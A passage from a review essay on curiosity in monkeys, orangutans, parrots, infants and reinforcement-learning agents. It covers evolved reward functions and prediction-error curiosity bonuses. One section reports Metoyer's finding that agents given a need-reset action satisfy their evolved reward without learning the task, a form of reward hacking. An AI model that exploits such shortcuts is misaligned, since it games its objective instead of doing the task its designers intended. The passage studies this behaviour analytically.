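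The researchers also sent an unfamiliar man towards six of the groups with a box of corn or some peanuts, and recorded what share of the monkeys came within a metre of him. Groups more relaxed about the man also touched, sniffed and bit the new things more, including the seashells, which have nothing to do with people. They didn't approach the things more often, though. Forss and colleagues conclude that being used to people increases curiosity in general. This is plausible, but only one group in the study avoided people, and monkeys that had often received corn from researchers may have been hoping for more.

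Captivity also affects how animals treat objects that don't frighten them. Laumer, Kansal and colleagues (2025), in *Wild and zoo-housed orangutans differ in how they explore objects*, analysed about 12,000 occasions when Sumatran orangutans handled and inspected an object in daily life. The zoo orangutans explored more often and used 123 different exploratory actions, 13 of which involved tools. The wild orangutans used 63, three of which involved tools. Most of the objects were familiar, so fear of novelty can't explain the difference.

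The toys and puzzles in zoos allow more kinds of action, but the zoo orangutans also used a greater variety of actions than wild ones on branches, leaves and other natural objects that both groups had. Free time may matter more for orangutans than it did for the vervets. Exploration by young wild orangutans fell almost to zero at about age eight, when their mothers wean them and they have to find all their own food. Zoo orangutans showed no such fall.

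In both settings, an orangutan that began exploring an object kept at it for about thirty seconds. Actions that occurred in both settings also first appeared at about the same ages. Laumer and colleagues take this as evidence that the order in which these skills develop is largely fixed, while surroundings affect how often and how widely the animals use them.

Company also affects curiosity. Forss and colleagues describe an earlier study in which wild orangutans had new objects near them for months and explored them only on the rare occasions when they had just seen a familiar person do so. Schuppli, Nellissen and colleagues (2023) used a less strange object in *Ecological, social, and intrinsic factors affecting wild orangutans’ curiosity*. They filled a hollow log with forest honey, hung it in the trees near 23 wild orangutans, and recorded 170 reactions.

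Orangutans looked at the log for longer and moved closer to it when a companion was approaching. They touched it in only 14 trials, and a companion was approaching in 11 of those. Young orangutans looked for almost four minutes on average, mothers for less than two, and adult males for about half a minute. The honey makes these results harder to interpret, since an orangutan that follows a companion towards honey may only want a share.

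This experiment also shows why boldness and curiosity need separate measures. The young orangutans approached soonest, but they were more likely than adult males to scratch or make alarmed sounds. When fruit was plentiful, orangutans looked at the log for longer but took longer to approach it. Schuppli and colleagues infer that attraction to new things, fear of them and the tendency to examine them vary independently. A single score like the one for great tits can't distinguish an animal that is both fascinated and frightened from one that isn't interested.

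### Paying for information that cannot be used

For almost 75 years, psychologists have tested animals for terminal curiosity by offering them information they can't use. Ajuwon, Monteiro and colleagues (2024) review the results in *To know or not to know?*

In a typical experiment, an animal chooses between two options, waits about ten seconds, and then receives either food or nothing. If it chose the informative option, a signal immediately shows which outcome is coming. Otherwise, it finds out only when the wait ends. The signal doesn't change the outcome, so its value of information is zero.

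Humans, monkeys, rats, mice, pigeons and starlings all prefer the informative option. Pigeons and starlings still choose it when it gives only a fifth as much food as the alternative. Rats stop choosing it when it means giving up a great deal of food. Goldfish showed no preference, although they had learned how the options worked.

An animal might choose a signal of whether food is coming because it dislikes uncertainty, which would be a form of curiosity. But it might also choose the signal because a light that always precedes food becomes pleasant in itself. If the light that means no food isn't equally unpleasant, the informative option will be more attractive overall. Pigeons seem to fit this second explanation, because they don't work for signals that clearly indicate only bad outcomes. Rats fit it less well, since they preferred the informative option even when no conspicuous signal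 indicated food.

A study of starlings suggests another explanation for this preference. A wild bird that learns no food is coming can leave and look elsewhere, so the information is nearly always useful. Starlings may therefore have evolved a rule to seek it. They still pursue the signal in a laboratory, where it does them no good because they have to wait anyway. Whether this counts as terminal curiosity depends on whether they want the knowledge itself or are following a rule for finding food.

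Ajuwon and colleagues consider the evidence for humanlike curiosity strongest in macaques. These monkeys want information about an outcome more when the outcome is more uncertain, and they prefer to get it sooner. Some of the dopamine neurons that respond to the value of food and water also respond to the value of information. But nearly all of these experiments offer information about food that will arrive within seconds. People may also be curious about how a novel ends or what happened before the Big Bang, and few experiments have offered animals anything comparable.

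### Why moderate uncertainty is attractive

A creature that found all uncertainty interesting could spend its life watching raindrops hit the ground, because there would always be another drop to predict, even though it would learn nothing. Infants and children partly avoid this problem because they look longest at sequences that are neither very simple nor very complex.

To test whether monkeys would also act on such a preference, Iki, Iwaoki and colleagues (2026), in *Intrinsic recreation of moderately uncertain events in macaques*, gave eleven Japanese macaques a touchscreen game with no food reward. Pressing a button made a puppet pop up from behind a hedge. One button made it appear in nearly the same place every time. Another made it appear around a place that shifted from time to time, so a monkey could partly predict it. A second experiment paired this moderately uncertain button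 with one that made the puppet appear anywhere at random.

Macaques often favour a particular colour or side of the screen, so the researchers compared their choices with those in sessions where the buttons made sounds but no puppet appeared. The puppets raised the share of choices for the moderately uncertain button from 47.5% to 57.1% when the alternative was predictable, and from 46.4% to 59.9% when it was random. The monkeys were also two to three times as quick to press that button again as to press the alternative again.

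The effect on choices was modest, and the researchers could detect it only by comparing with sessions without puppets. Only eight monkeys played enough for the first analysis and five for the second. But the preference is useful evidence, because the monkeys gained only another look at the puppet, and restlessness or boldness wouldn't explain why they favoured one button over the other.

de Boer and colleagues measured something closer to learning itself in eight-month-old infants. A shape appeared in the middle of a screen, vanished, and reappeared in one of four places. In each sequence it favoured one place, which it chose 60%, 80% or 100% of the time. The researchers calculated how much each appearance should change an observer's expectations, a quantity called information gain:

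D = Σ p_new · log₂(p_new / p_old)

The sum covers the four places, and p_old and p_new are the probabilities of each place before and after the latest appearance. At the start, each place has a probability of 25%. If the shape then appears at the top left, an observer might raise that place to 40% and lower the others to 20%. This gives an information gain of about 0.08 bits. If the shape keeps appearing there and the observer updates by the same rule, the tenth appearance adds only about 0.001 bits, because the observer has almost nothing left to learn.

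The infants looked longer when an appearance offered more information, even after the researchers controlled for how surprising it was. Some infants adjusted their looking to the information much more than others. Sixty of the children took an intelligence test at about three and a half. How much they had adjusted their looking as infants accounted for 22% of the variation in their scores, and differences in their parents' education didn't explain the link.

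That result is tentative. The researchers had planned to fit a straight line, which showed no significant relationship. The 22% comes from a flexible curve, which can fit noise in such a small sample, and a simpler curve explained only 10%. The link appeared only among the most curious third of the infants, about twenty children. If the link is real, curious infants may learn more because they attend to what they can learn from. But some other trait could make a child both attentive as an infant and good at tests later.

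### Looking for an explanation

Wanting an explanation goes beyond attending to informative events. Smith, Lambert and colleagues (2025) compared this kind of curiosity in three-year-olds and kea, playful New Zealand parrots, in *Epistemic Curiosity in Kea Parrots and Human Children*. Seventeen kea and 31 children learned to push a block into a box, which released a peanut for the kea and a sticker for the children. In some trials, the researchers secretly disabled the mechanism and delivered the reward by hand. Looking inside the box couldn't get them another reward, but it might show what had gone wrong.

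More of the kea (88%) than the children (48%) looked inside the box at least once. But the kea peeked just as often whether or not the box had worked, while the children tended to peek more when it had failed, especially once the researcher had left them alone. The main test, planned in advance, showed only a trend (p = 0.084), and the clearer differences came from further analyses.

The kea may be interested in looking inside things, whatever they contain. In an earlier experiment, kea that had already seen which of two tubes contained food kept peering into both ends of both tubes. Or they may not have noticed that the mechanism had failed, or not understood it well enough to be puzzled. The children had heard an explanation of how the box worked and always had the working trials first, whereas the order varied for the kea. So the experiment doesn't establish that kea lack curiosity about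 causes, but it does show that an animal can explore more than a child by a simple count while showing less sign of wanting an explanation.

### An inherited drive and a learner without one

Exploration starts early and persists without food, and great tits can be bred to explore quickly or slowly. These findings all support the view that evolution supplied a drive to explore. Species also differ in ways that suit how they live. As Iki and colleagues note, chacma baboons, which eat many kinds of food, tend to show more interest in new objects than geladas, which are specialized plant-eaters. How the drive is expressed also depends heavily on rearing and company, since among both vervets and orangutans, animals with much the same inheritance explored very differently.

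Evolution had shaped the brains of all these animals and children, though, and no experimenter can raise an animal or child without that inheritance. A deprived or frightened monkey may explore very little, but it still has a monkey's reward system. These studies therefore can't show whether a learner that started with no reward for discovery would become curious through experience alone. To test that, researchers need learners whose reward functions they can choose.

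## Computer simulations in which reward functions evolve

Researchers can choose a simulated learner's reward function themselves or leave the choice to a process like natural selection. In the second case, they define fitness, for example as the number of meals an agent eats in its life, and see which reward functions produce the fittest agents. If the fittest agents are the ones rewarded for exploring, even though exploring adds nothing to fitness by itself, the simulation shows how natural selection could have given animals a similar drive.

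### Two searches, one inside the other

In 2009, Singh and colleagues separated two searches. The outer search, like evolution, compares reward functions only by the fitness of the agents that have them. The inner search is the learning that each agent does during its life, when it pursues only its reward.

In a fuller account published in 2010, Singh and colleagues define the best reward function for an agent A as

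r* = arg max over r in R of 𝔼_{E∼P} 𝔼_{h∼⟨A(r),E⟩} [ F(h) ]

R is the set of candidate reward functions, and r is one of them. E is an environment drawn at random from a range of possible environments, P. The history h is everything that happens in one life of agent A as it learns from r in E, and F(h) is the fitness of that life. Each 𝔼 stands for an average, the first over environments and the second over the lives an agent might have in one of them. "Arg max" means choosing the r with the highest average fitness.

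Suppose there are two equally likely environments. Agents rewarded only for food eat 10 meals in the first and 20 in the second, while agents also rewarded for exploring eat 25 and 15. The averages are 15 and 20, so the outer search selects the reward function that includes exploring, even though it does worse in the second environment.

R always includes a reward that copies fitness, so the best reward in R can never do worse than that one, and it may do better because real learners have short lives and limited abilities. Singh and colleagues quote Samuelson and Swinkels, who argue, much as Yudkowsky did, that valuing intermediate things such as eating and sex gives people an evolutionary advantage because they don't fully understand how the world works.

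### The boxes experiment

The main experiment takes place on a six-by-six grid divided into four rooms. Two of the four corners contain boxes, and which of the six possible placements is used varies between lives but not within one. A closed box contains food. When the agent opens a box, it has one step to eat the food before it escapes. The box then stays open and empty, with a 10% chance of closing at each step. Each meal adds one to fitness and satisfies the agent's hunger for one step.

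Singh and colleagues tested 54,000 reward functions. Each assigned a number between −1 and 1 to every combination of the agent's hunger and the state of the two boxes. In one version, agents lived for 10,000 steps and could find food throughout. In the other, they lived for 20,000 steps, and the boxes were empty for the first 10,000. The table shows the winning reward function for each version, along with the best one that depended only on whether the agent had just eaten.

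| Situation | Food throughout: winner | Food throughout: eating only | Food in second half: winner | Food in second half: eating only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just ate, both boxes open | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Just ate, one box open | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Hungry, one box just opened, other already open | 0.2 | −0.005 | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, one box just opened, other closed | 0.1 | −0.005 | −0.01 | −0.01 |
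| Hungry, both boxes open | −0.01 | −0.005 | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, one box open | −0.05 | −0.005 | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, both boxes closed | −0.02 | −0.005 | −0.05 | −0.01 |

Both winning reward functions gave the most for eating, but they also favoured having just opened a box and not yet eaten over other hungry states. When food was always available, opening a box earned 0.1 or 0.2, and every other hungry state carried a small penalty. When food came late, opening a box earned −0.01 and the other hungry states earned −0.05. Opening a box was still better by 0.04, and only the differences matter, because adding the same amount to every reward would leave the best behaviour unchanged.

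That small difference matters a great deal in the first half of the agent's life, when there is no food. An agent rewarded only for eating gets −0.01 at every step whatever it does, so its reward can't teach it to reach the boxes. An agent with the winning reward spends those 10,000 steps learning where the boxes are, how to get to them through the gaps between rooms, and how to open them. Once food appears, it eats at a nearly constant rate. The agent rewarded only for eating starts slowly because it still has to learn that opening boxes leads to food.

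The winning reward also did better when food was available throughout. It led agents to run back and forth between the boxes and eat from both, while agents rewarded only for eating mostly waited beside one. Singh and colleagues had chosen the 10% chance of closing to make running back and forth worthwhile, because a box takes ten steps to close on average and the walk to the other one usually takes fewer. Some other reward functions gave agents too strong a taste for play. These agents opened boxes even more often but failed to stop and eat, which reduced their fitness.

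Even the best reward function based only on eating encouraged some exploration. An agent's estimates of each action's value start close to zero. If hunger brings a small penalty, actions the agent has already tried soon look worse than untried ones, so it tries something else. A reward function that gave zero for hunger lacked this side effect and did much worse.

The winning agents value opening boxes without having to learn that it leads to food, so the motive is built in, as Berlyne concluded about exploration in animals. But it is a motive to open boxes, not exactly to know things, because an agent gets the same reward for opening a box the thousandth time, when it has nothing left to learn about the box.

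The experiment also shows how evolution and learning can play different roles. In every environment, food comes from just-opened boxes, so the outer search can build that fact into the reward. The location of the boxes varies, so each agent has to learn it. This fits Turner's argument that the genome can't locate most concepts in the brain, since the reward needs only a few simple signals and the agent learns the rest.

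### A reward for things not done recently

The 2010 account adds an experiment that comes closer to curiosity. An agent lives in a three-by-three grid whose rows are dead-end corridors, with a worm at the end of one. When the agent eats the worm, another appears at the end of one of the other two corridors, chosen at random. The agent can't see a worm until it is on the same square.

This agent learns a model of what each action leads to, and plans with it. The model uses only what the agent can observe at that moment, so it doesn't include which corridors the agent has just checked. As a result, the agent expects worms where it found them before. If rewarded only for eating, it usually gets stuck and eats about one worm in a life of 10,000 steps, while an agent that moves at random eats about 60.

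The outer search could combine a reward for eating with a reward for doing things the agent hadn't done recently:

r = β_F · φ_F + β_c · (1 − 1/c)

φ_F is 1 when the agent has just eaten and 0 otherwise. The number c counts the steps since the agent last took the same action in the same situation. The two β values set the strength of each part. The winning values were 0.147 for eating and 0.989 for the other part, and agents with that reward ate about 409 worms. An action last taken ten steps ago earns 0.989 × 0.9, or about 0.89, which is roughly six times the reward for eating.

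An observer might say that this agent was far more interested in variety than in food, although the outer search measured only the number of worms eaten. The interest never fades, because the worm keeps moving and the agent always has a reason to check the corridors again. But the agent visits the same nine squares all its life, and the reward for variety makes up for its lack of memory rather than leading it to knowledge it will keep. An agent that could remember which corridors it had checked would need such a reward less.

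Singh and colleagues conclude that a major function of intrinsic rewards is to compensate for an agent's limitations. If so, the drives that selection favours depend on the learner's architecture as well as its environment. A machine with an excellent memory and plenty of knowledge might not evolve the drives that suit a forgetful animal, even if both had to find food in the same place.

### Earlier and later ways to evolve a reward

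Researchers had combined evolution and learning in this way well before Singh's group did. In *Interactions between Learning and Evolution*, Ackley and Littman (1992) simulated creatures that inherited a way of judging how good their situation was, which stayed fixed for life. The creatures learned to act in ways that led to situations they judged better. In reinforcement learning terms, they inherited something like value estimates, which an agent ordinarily has to learn from its rewards.

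Trying every candidate reward function, as Singh and colleagues did, soon becomes impractical as the number of candidates grows. Niekum (2010), in *Evolved Intrinsic Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, represented reward functions as small computer programs and used genetic programming to find a good one. Genetic programming keeps a population of programs, favours those that score well, and varies them to make the next generation.

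Niekum tested it in another of the Singh group's worlds, which has food in one corner and water in another. Only eating adds to fitness, but a thirsty agent can't eat. In the original experiment, the best of 3,240 reward functions gave 0.04 less reward for being hungry and thirsty than for being only hungry. Every reward function that beat the best eating-only reward included some penalty for thirst. Agents with penalties much larger than 0.04 did badly because they drank so often that they neglected to eat.

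Niekum's evolved programs did better than the best reward from that exhaustive search, and slightly better still when they could also use the agent's position. Giving the programs as many as four random numbers as extra inputs slowed the search only a little, since evolution soon favoured programs that ignored them. These were early results from one very small world, but they suggest that selection can identify which facts a reward should depend on, provided the programs have access to those facts.

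In both approaches an experimenter scores the agents and chooses the winners. Kanagawa and Doya (2024), in *Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action*, left that to birth and death. Their agents move around a flat world looking for food. Eating supplies energy, while moving and simply staying alive use it up. Agents with more energy are more likely to reproduce and less likely to die, and the risk of death also rises with age. A child starts with a network of random weights, so it inherits no skills, but it does inherit its parent's reward function with small random changes:

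r = w_food · n + 0.01 · w_act · |a|

Here n is the number of pieces of food eaten at that step, and |a| is the strength of the agent's movement. The two weights, w_food and w_act, evolve. They started close to zero and could range from −10 to 10. Kanagawa and Doya ran the simulation five times, for 300 to 400 generations each.

A positive reward for food evolved in all five runs, usually with a weight above 4. The reward for movement varied by chance between runs in the same world. In three runs it became slightly negative, which acts like tiredness and saves energy. In the other two it became strongly positive, so agents enjoyed moving for its own sake, even though this wasted energy and could make them worse at finding food. Kanagawa and Doya guess that enjoying movement helps newborn agents, which haven't eaten yet and have no other reason to go anywhere.

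The environment also affected the result. When the food occasionally moved from one corner to another, movement was mostly unrewarding in all five runs. When food was very easy to find, neither weight evolved much, because agents survived well enough with almost any reward function. So a harsher world doesn't always favour a drive to explore, and a very easy one may favour no particular drive.

### Whether novelty matters most at the start

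If a taste for movement helps newborns but hinders experienced foragers, the best reward might change with age. Nadelsticher Ruvalcaba (2026), in *Evolutionary Discovery of Developmental Reward Schedules in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, let evolution choose how the strengths of three drives should change over the course of training. The agents lived in MiniGrid, a collection of small grid worlds with keys, doors and other objects. In addition to the reward for completing the task, an agent received

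0.003 × [ α(t) · agency + β(t) · novelty + γ(t) · reactivity ]

Agency is 1 whenever the agent moves, turns, or changes what it is carrying. Novelty is 1/√N on the Nth visit to a state, so it falls from 1 on the first visit to 0.1 on the hundredth. Reactivity rises as the agent gets closer to the goal. Evolution set the three weights, α, β and γ, at five points in training, and the weights changed smoothly between those points. Nadelsticher Ruvalcaba based the drives on stages of human development, in which infants first discover that they can make things happen, then become interested in novelty, and as adolescents become especially sensitive to reward.

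Four evolutionary methods searched for schedules on two tasks, and in all eight cases novelty had the largest weight at the start. A hand-designed schedule that followed the human order failed completely on both tasks, as did one with equal weights throughout.

The evidence here that a learner should begin by being curious is weaker than it seems. On the first task, the best evolved schedule earned an average of 0.744, compared with 0.668 for the task reward alone. On the second, one method's schedule earned 0.902 against 0.871, and the other three did worse than the task reward alone. Two of those failed completely with seven of the ten random seeds. There were no significance tests. The search for the second task also made no progress after its first generation, so those schedules were the best of a random starting set, and evolution did little to improve them. Finally, a large weight for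 novelty doesn't mean that novelty supplied most of the reward, because the novelty bonus shrinks with each visit and the agency bonus does not.

### An evolved reward in an unfamiliar world

An evolved drive is more useful if it also helps in environments where it did not evolve. Metoyer (2026), in *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut*, used MiniGrid to test whether an evolved drive does this. Metoyer published the search method and all the main comparisons before starting the search, which made it impossible to pick the most flattering comparison afterwards.

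Each candidate reward consisted of four needs. Seeing a new view relieved one of them, and picking something up, putting something down, and opening or closing a door relieved the others (opening a box also counted for the last). Every need h starts at 0.5 and changes at each step:

h′ = h + g − s · e, kept between 0 and 1

The number e is 1 if the relevant event has just happened and 0 otherwise. The relief s is how much the event reduces the need, and g is how fast the need grows back. The agent's reward is the total over the four needs of

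w · (h² − h′²)

where w is the weight of the need. An agent with a positive weight is therefore rewarded when a need falls and penalized when it grows. Three numbers for each of four needs make twelve numbers to search over.

Metoyer searched with CMA-ES, an evolutionary method that generates new candidates near the ones that have done well, and with random sampling. Each method tried 120 candidates on two tasks, with three training runs per task, for a total of 1,440 runs across both methods. Metoyer then retested the three best candidates from each method in another 120 runs and kept the winner from each. Fitness was the average success rate over all of training, so a reward that helped agents learn early scored higher than one that helped them late.

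Both training tasks involved picking up a key and opening a door, and the evolved reward suited them well. Its need for new views returned after being met, but its needs for picking up, putting down and opening did not, so it rewarded only the first of each of these actions in an episode.

The unseen task was harder. The agent had to go through one door to find a key in a side room, then open a locked door to reach its target. The average success rate was 0.457 with the evolved reward, 0.298 with the winner of the random search, 0.064 with a standard novelty bonus, and 0.004 with the task reward alone. Metoyer had registered these three comparisons in advance, and the evolved reward did clearly better in all of them.

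Drives selected on two tasks thus helped on a third, though one unseen task is a narrow test, and it shared keys and doors with the first two. The novelty bonus helped surprisingly little by itself. The evolved reward also favored new views, but it rewarded agents for handling objects too, as the winning rewards did in the boxes experiment. In worlds full of keys and doors, a tendency to handle objects apparently helps an agent more than a tendency to look around.

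The evolved reward was still far from the best available. Metoyer counted a run as solved if the agent succeeded at least 90% of the time by the end of training. The evolved reward solved 4 of 20 runs, while a reward from Metoyer's earlier work solved all 20, with an average success rate of 0.768. But Metoyer had built information about which events mattered in this task into the earlier reward, which rewarded only exploring, picking up the key, and opening the door that was locked at the start. Its need to open that door also kept growing until the agent did so. The evolved reward may have done worse because the first door the agent came to satisfied its need to open something, though Metoyer did not test this explanation. On one of the training tasks, where the earlier reward had no such information, it scored only 0.073, compared with 0.349 for the evolved reward.

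The two search methods also produced surprisingly different drives. Putting things down had the largest weight in the evolved reward, while the best reward from the random search slightly penalized it. The evolved reward showed no advantage in the registered tests on either of the tasks used in the search. Some features of an evolved reward may therefore be harmless accidents, so an inherited drive was not necessarily useful.

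### A shortcut that the search never met

Metoyer then trained new agents with the evolved reward on one of the original tasks, but gave them an additional action that set all four needs to zero without penalty. The average success rate fell from 0.829 to 0.136, and the number of runs that solved the task fell from all 20 to 4. These agents did even worse than agents trained with only the task reward, which averaged 0.286, though those runs used different random seeds.

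The action was so attractive because an agent that resets its needs on the first step immediately earns 0.64, the most that any behaviour can earn from this reward in an episode. Satisfying the need for new views accounts for 0.554 × 0.5², or about 0.14, of this. The same calculation gives 0.16 for picking something up, 0.24 for putting something down and 0.10 for opening something. The last three needs don't grow back, so after the reset the agent gets nothing extra for picking up a key or opening a door.

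Late in training, the agents chose the reset action on about 8% of steps, less often than if they had picked among their seven actions at random, so they had not come to overuse it. Their overall behaviour remained close to random. They could satisfy their drives without learning anything about the task.

Metoyer had predicted the collapse before running the test, by working out that a reset on the first step would be rewarded. The search couldn't have prevented it, because no agent in the search could reset, so no candidate reward lost fitness by making resets attractive. This is much like people's use of contraception, since in both cases the shortcut is available as the learner grows up, and the inherited reward is the same for the shortcut as for the real thing. Metoyer recommends including foreseeable shortcuts in the environments used for selection, though this would help only with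 the shortcuts that designers think of.

### Rewards written by language models

Twelve numbers leave little room for surprising motives. Bolouri, Mehenni and Toyama (2026), in *Habitats*, allowed far more variety by having language models write the reward functions as computer programs. In this Google DeepMind system, one model looks at the current population and suggests what kind of goal to try next, and another writes the program. A new agent then learns to pursue that goal.

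The system tests every agent on every reward. It keeps a reward only if the agent trained on it scores higher on it than all the other agents and random behaviour. For example, if an agent trained to jump ran faster than the agent trained to run, the system would discard the reward for running. This selects goals that can be learned and that each require a distinct skill. Unlike in the other experiments, nobody specifies an outcome that the goals should serve, such as meals or completed tasks.

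Bolouri and colleagues used a simple world of playing cards and three simulated bodies, including a two-legged "cheetah". The cheetah evolved goals that included galloping backwards, crawling forwards and jumping on the spot. In the card world, simple goals such as putting cards in ascending order led to more elaborate ones involving prime numbers.

By the end, the behaviours were 1.8 times as diverse as those from a version without the planning model, and 2.5 times as diverse as those from a version that wrote each reward from scratch. The planning model didn't consistently make agents better at their own goals. Averaged over all generations, agents' skill was 0.78 with the planning model and 0.84 without it, on a scale from 0 to 1. In the final generation, it was 0.85 with the model and 0.82 without it.

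The evolved skills were also useful for other tasks. Bolouri and colleagues took 15 agents from the card world and trained a controller to switch among them on ten new tasks. After 10,000 practice games, the controller won about 62% of comparisons with agents that had trained on the new tasks from scratch for 20,000 games. That figure leaves out the computation used to evolve the 15 agents, and each version of the system was run only three times per environment.

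*Habitats* illustrates how many goals a learner can have in the same body and world. A simulated cheetah whose goal is to run backwards is no less competent than one whose goal is to run forwards. The paper also suggests that practising many arbitrary goals can prepare a learner for tasks nobody has set yet, which is one of the benefits people attribute to curiosity. But each agent pursues only its own fixed goal, and the variety comes from differences between agents in the population.

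### What the designers decide in advance

Selection can only favor drives that an experiment's design allows. In the boxes experiment, a reward could depend on hunger and the state of the boxes but not on whether the agent had been somewhere before, so a general interest in new places could not have evolved. In the worm experiment, the designers included variety as one of only two ingredients of the reward because they expected it to help. Kanagawa and Doya's agents could evolve a reward for movement but not for novelty. Niekum's programs could vary more, but they had no record of where the agent had already been.

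These experiments therefore show that selection will strengthen something like curiosity when it is already available and improves fitness, but not that selection would produce it from scratch. The rewards in *Habitats* can keep track of past events, so they could in principle come to favor novelty without anyone designing them to. But the models that write these rewards were trained on human text, so if one wrote a reward for discovery, the idea might have come from that text.

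The worlds are also tiny, which makes the outer search affordable. Metoyer's 1,560 search runs cost about 22 dollars in computing. Nobody could train a large language model from scratch 1,560 times to compare reward functions, so its developers have to choose most of its rewards by judgement or test them on smaller models. A reward selected on small models might fail in a large one that can find shortcuts the small ones didn't.

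## Artificial agents that are rewarded for curiosity

Designers can also skip the evolutionary search and write a reward for curiosity themselves. They then have to define "interesting" as a number the agent can calculate from its own experience, and small differences in the formula can produce very different behaviour.

Jürgen Schmidhuber, who later proposed the Gödel machine, built two of the earliest versions and describes both in *Driven by Compression Progress* (2008). Each agent has a predictor, a network that guesses what the agent will observe next. In the first version, from 1990, the reward at time t is the predictor's error:

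r(t) = e(t)

In the second, from 1991, the reward depends on how much the predictor improves. In its simplest form, this is the fall in error since the previous look:

r(t) = e(t−1) − e(t)

Suppose an agent can watch a television showing static, a familiar scene, or a puzzle with a pattern it can learn. It looks at each one six times.

| What the agent watches | Prediction error on each look | Total reward for error | Total reward for progress |
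|---|---|---|---|
| Static | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | 5.4 | 0 |
| Familiar scene | 0.05, 0.05, 0.05, 0.05, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Puzzle | 0.9, 0.7, 0.5, 0.4, 0.3, 0.3 | 3.1 | 0.6 |

The 1990 version in effect rewards the agent for wrong predictions, and it gives the same reward for static and the puzzle on the first look. After that, the reward for static is always higher, and the difference grows as the agent learns the puzzle. The agent would end up watching static forever, although it learns nothing from it. Schmidhuber says the 1990 version was based on the optimistic assumption that a predictor with a large error would improve.

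The 1991 reward is highest for the puzzle, the only one of the three that the agent learns anything from. The agent receives 0.2, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1 on successive looks, and then nothing once the error settles at 0.3. It then has no reason to keep watching any of the three and would do better to look elsewhere.

In practice, the error on static would fluctuate. A fall from 0.95 to 0.85 would earn 0.1, but the next rise would cancel it. The total reward is the first error minus the last, so static earns almost nothing over time. This works only if rises count against the agent; otherwise static would be as attractive as before. Schmidhuber's 1991 system used a second network to predict how much the predictor would change in the long run. This network could learn that static changed the predictor very little.

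### The claim that progress explains beauty and science

Schmidhuber later expressed the same idea in terms of compression. An agent stores everything it has observed in as few bits as it can. If it discovers a pattern that shortens the record from 1,000 bits to 940, it earns a reward of 60. A dark room and a screen of static are both boring on this theory, because the agent can shorten its record of either one only a little, if at all.

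Schmidhuber believes that the reward for finding shorter descriptions explains much of human culture. Newton's law of gravity is a short rule that greatly compresses the record of falling apples and other objects, so finding it was a very large reward. In his account, something is beautiful to an observer who can describe it briefly, given what they already know, and it is interesting for as long as that description is getting shorter. A song that someone has just heard ten times no longer teaches them anything, while one with completely unfamiliar rhythms and harmonies may seem like noise. The most interesting song is somewhere in between. He thinks artists and scientists both look for new patterns, but scientists also write down exactly what the pattern is.

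His evidence for these wider claims is mostly anecdotal. For example, he noticed himself grinning in the mirror whenever he got better at juggling. He also excludes pleasures with other sources, such as loving a song because it recalls a first kiss, which makes it hard to say what would count against his account of beauty. His account of interest is easier to test. He suggests checking whether people enjoy a task most when their predictions are improving fastest. The infants who looked longer at more informative events fit this account, but looking time doesn't show what they enjoyed.

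Schmidhuber accepts that an ideal learner would discover for itself when exploring was useful. He would still build a reward for curiosity into real learners because, like a bonus for novelty, it saves them a lot of computation.

### Playing games without the score

Ady and colleagues mention a robot dog from 2007 that was rewarded for learning progress and shifted its attention to progressively harder situations. But Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues wrote in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* (2017) that there was no computationally feasible way to measure learning progress. They went back to rewarding prediction error and changed what the agent had to predict.

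An agent that tries to predict every pixel has a problem outdoors, because it can never predict how each leaf on a tree will move in the wind. Pathak and colleagues therefore trained one network to look at two successive images and work out which action the agent had taken between them. This network learns to represent whatever helps with that task, and leaves don't help. A second network predicts what the first network's representation will be after the next action. The reward is

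r = (η/2) · ‖φ̂(s′) − φ(s′)‖²

Here φ(s′) is the representation of the next state, φ̂(s′) is the prediction of it, and η sets the size of the reward.

The agent's first test was in a nine-room maze from the video game Doom, where the only reward besides curiosity was for finding a vest. When the vest was at least 270 steps away, an agent without curiosity never found it, while the curious agent quickly learned to. The curious agent still succeeded when static covered 40% of its view, but an agent that predicted pixels did much worse.

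Pathak and colleagues then trained an agent on Super Mario Bros. with no reward except curiosity. It got through more than 30% of the first level and learned to dodge and kill enemies, even though it was not penalized for dying. They suggest that dying early kept the agent in parts of the game it could already predict, so staying alive brought more reward.

The agent's progress ended at a pit that takes 15 to 20 precise key presses to cross. Pulkit Agrawal, one of the researchers, told Quanta Magazine that the agent died there every time, learned to predict this perfectly, and lost its curiosity about going further. Something similar happened when the researchers moved an agent from the first level to the third. It covered an average distance of 319 at first, but only 98 after more training with the curiosity reward. It had reached a place it couldn't pass, its reward had fallen almost to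 zero, and its skills slowly deteriorated.

Pathak and colleagues loosely compare this to boredom. But a person stuck at the pit might become more curious about what is on the other side. The agent can't, because its reward depends on errors in predicting what it observes, and it never observes the other side.

Knight (2017), in *Curiosity May Be Vital for Truly Smart AI*, reports that the cognitive scientist Brenden Lake was impressed by the Mario result but called it "a very egocentric form of curiosity". Unlike people, including children, the agent is curious only about things related to its own actions. This limitation comes from the same design that keeps it from staring at leaves. Its training does not lead its network to represent the leaves, so it cannot become curious about why they are moving, as a child may.

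### Fifty-four environments and a television

*Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) tested this kind of reward in 54 environments, 48 of them Atari games. In the main experiments, the agents received no game score and no signal that a game had ended, because the end signal can reveal too much about the goal. In Breakout, for instance, where the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks, an agent rewarded only for each moment it stays alive can score well.

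The curious agents scored higher than random play in 75% of the Atari games. They still did so in 70% of the games when the network that represented the images had fixed random weights instead of trained ones. Random play is a low standard, and in a few games, such as Atlantis and Ice Hockey, curious agents scored even lower. But in some games they scored about as well as agents rewarded for the score itself. In Super Mario Bros., a curious agent trained on 2,048 copies of the game at once discovered 11 levels, found secret rooms and defeated bosses.

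An agent rewarded only for curiosity can still score points in Breakout. As bricks disappear, the remaining pattern becomes more complicated and harder to predict, while losing the game brings back the familiar full wall. The agent therefore keeps the ball in play, which also earns points. In Pong, an agent trained to win would try to end rallies, but when Burda and colleagues used the curiosity reward to train both sides, the rallies became so long that they broke the game software.

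Burda and colleagues suggest that curiosity works well in these games because the designers arranged them to lead human players from one new thing to the next. The results may therefore reflect the design of the games as much as the reward, and an agent in a less carefully arranged world might achieve much less.

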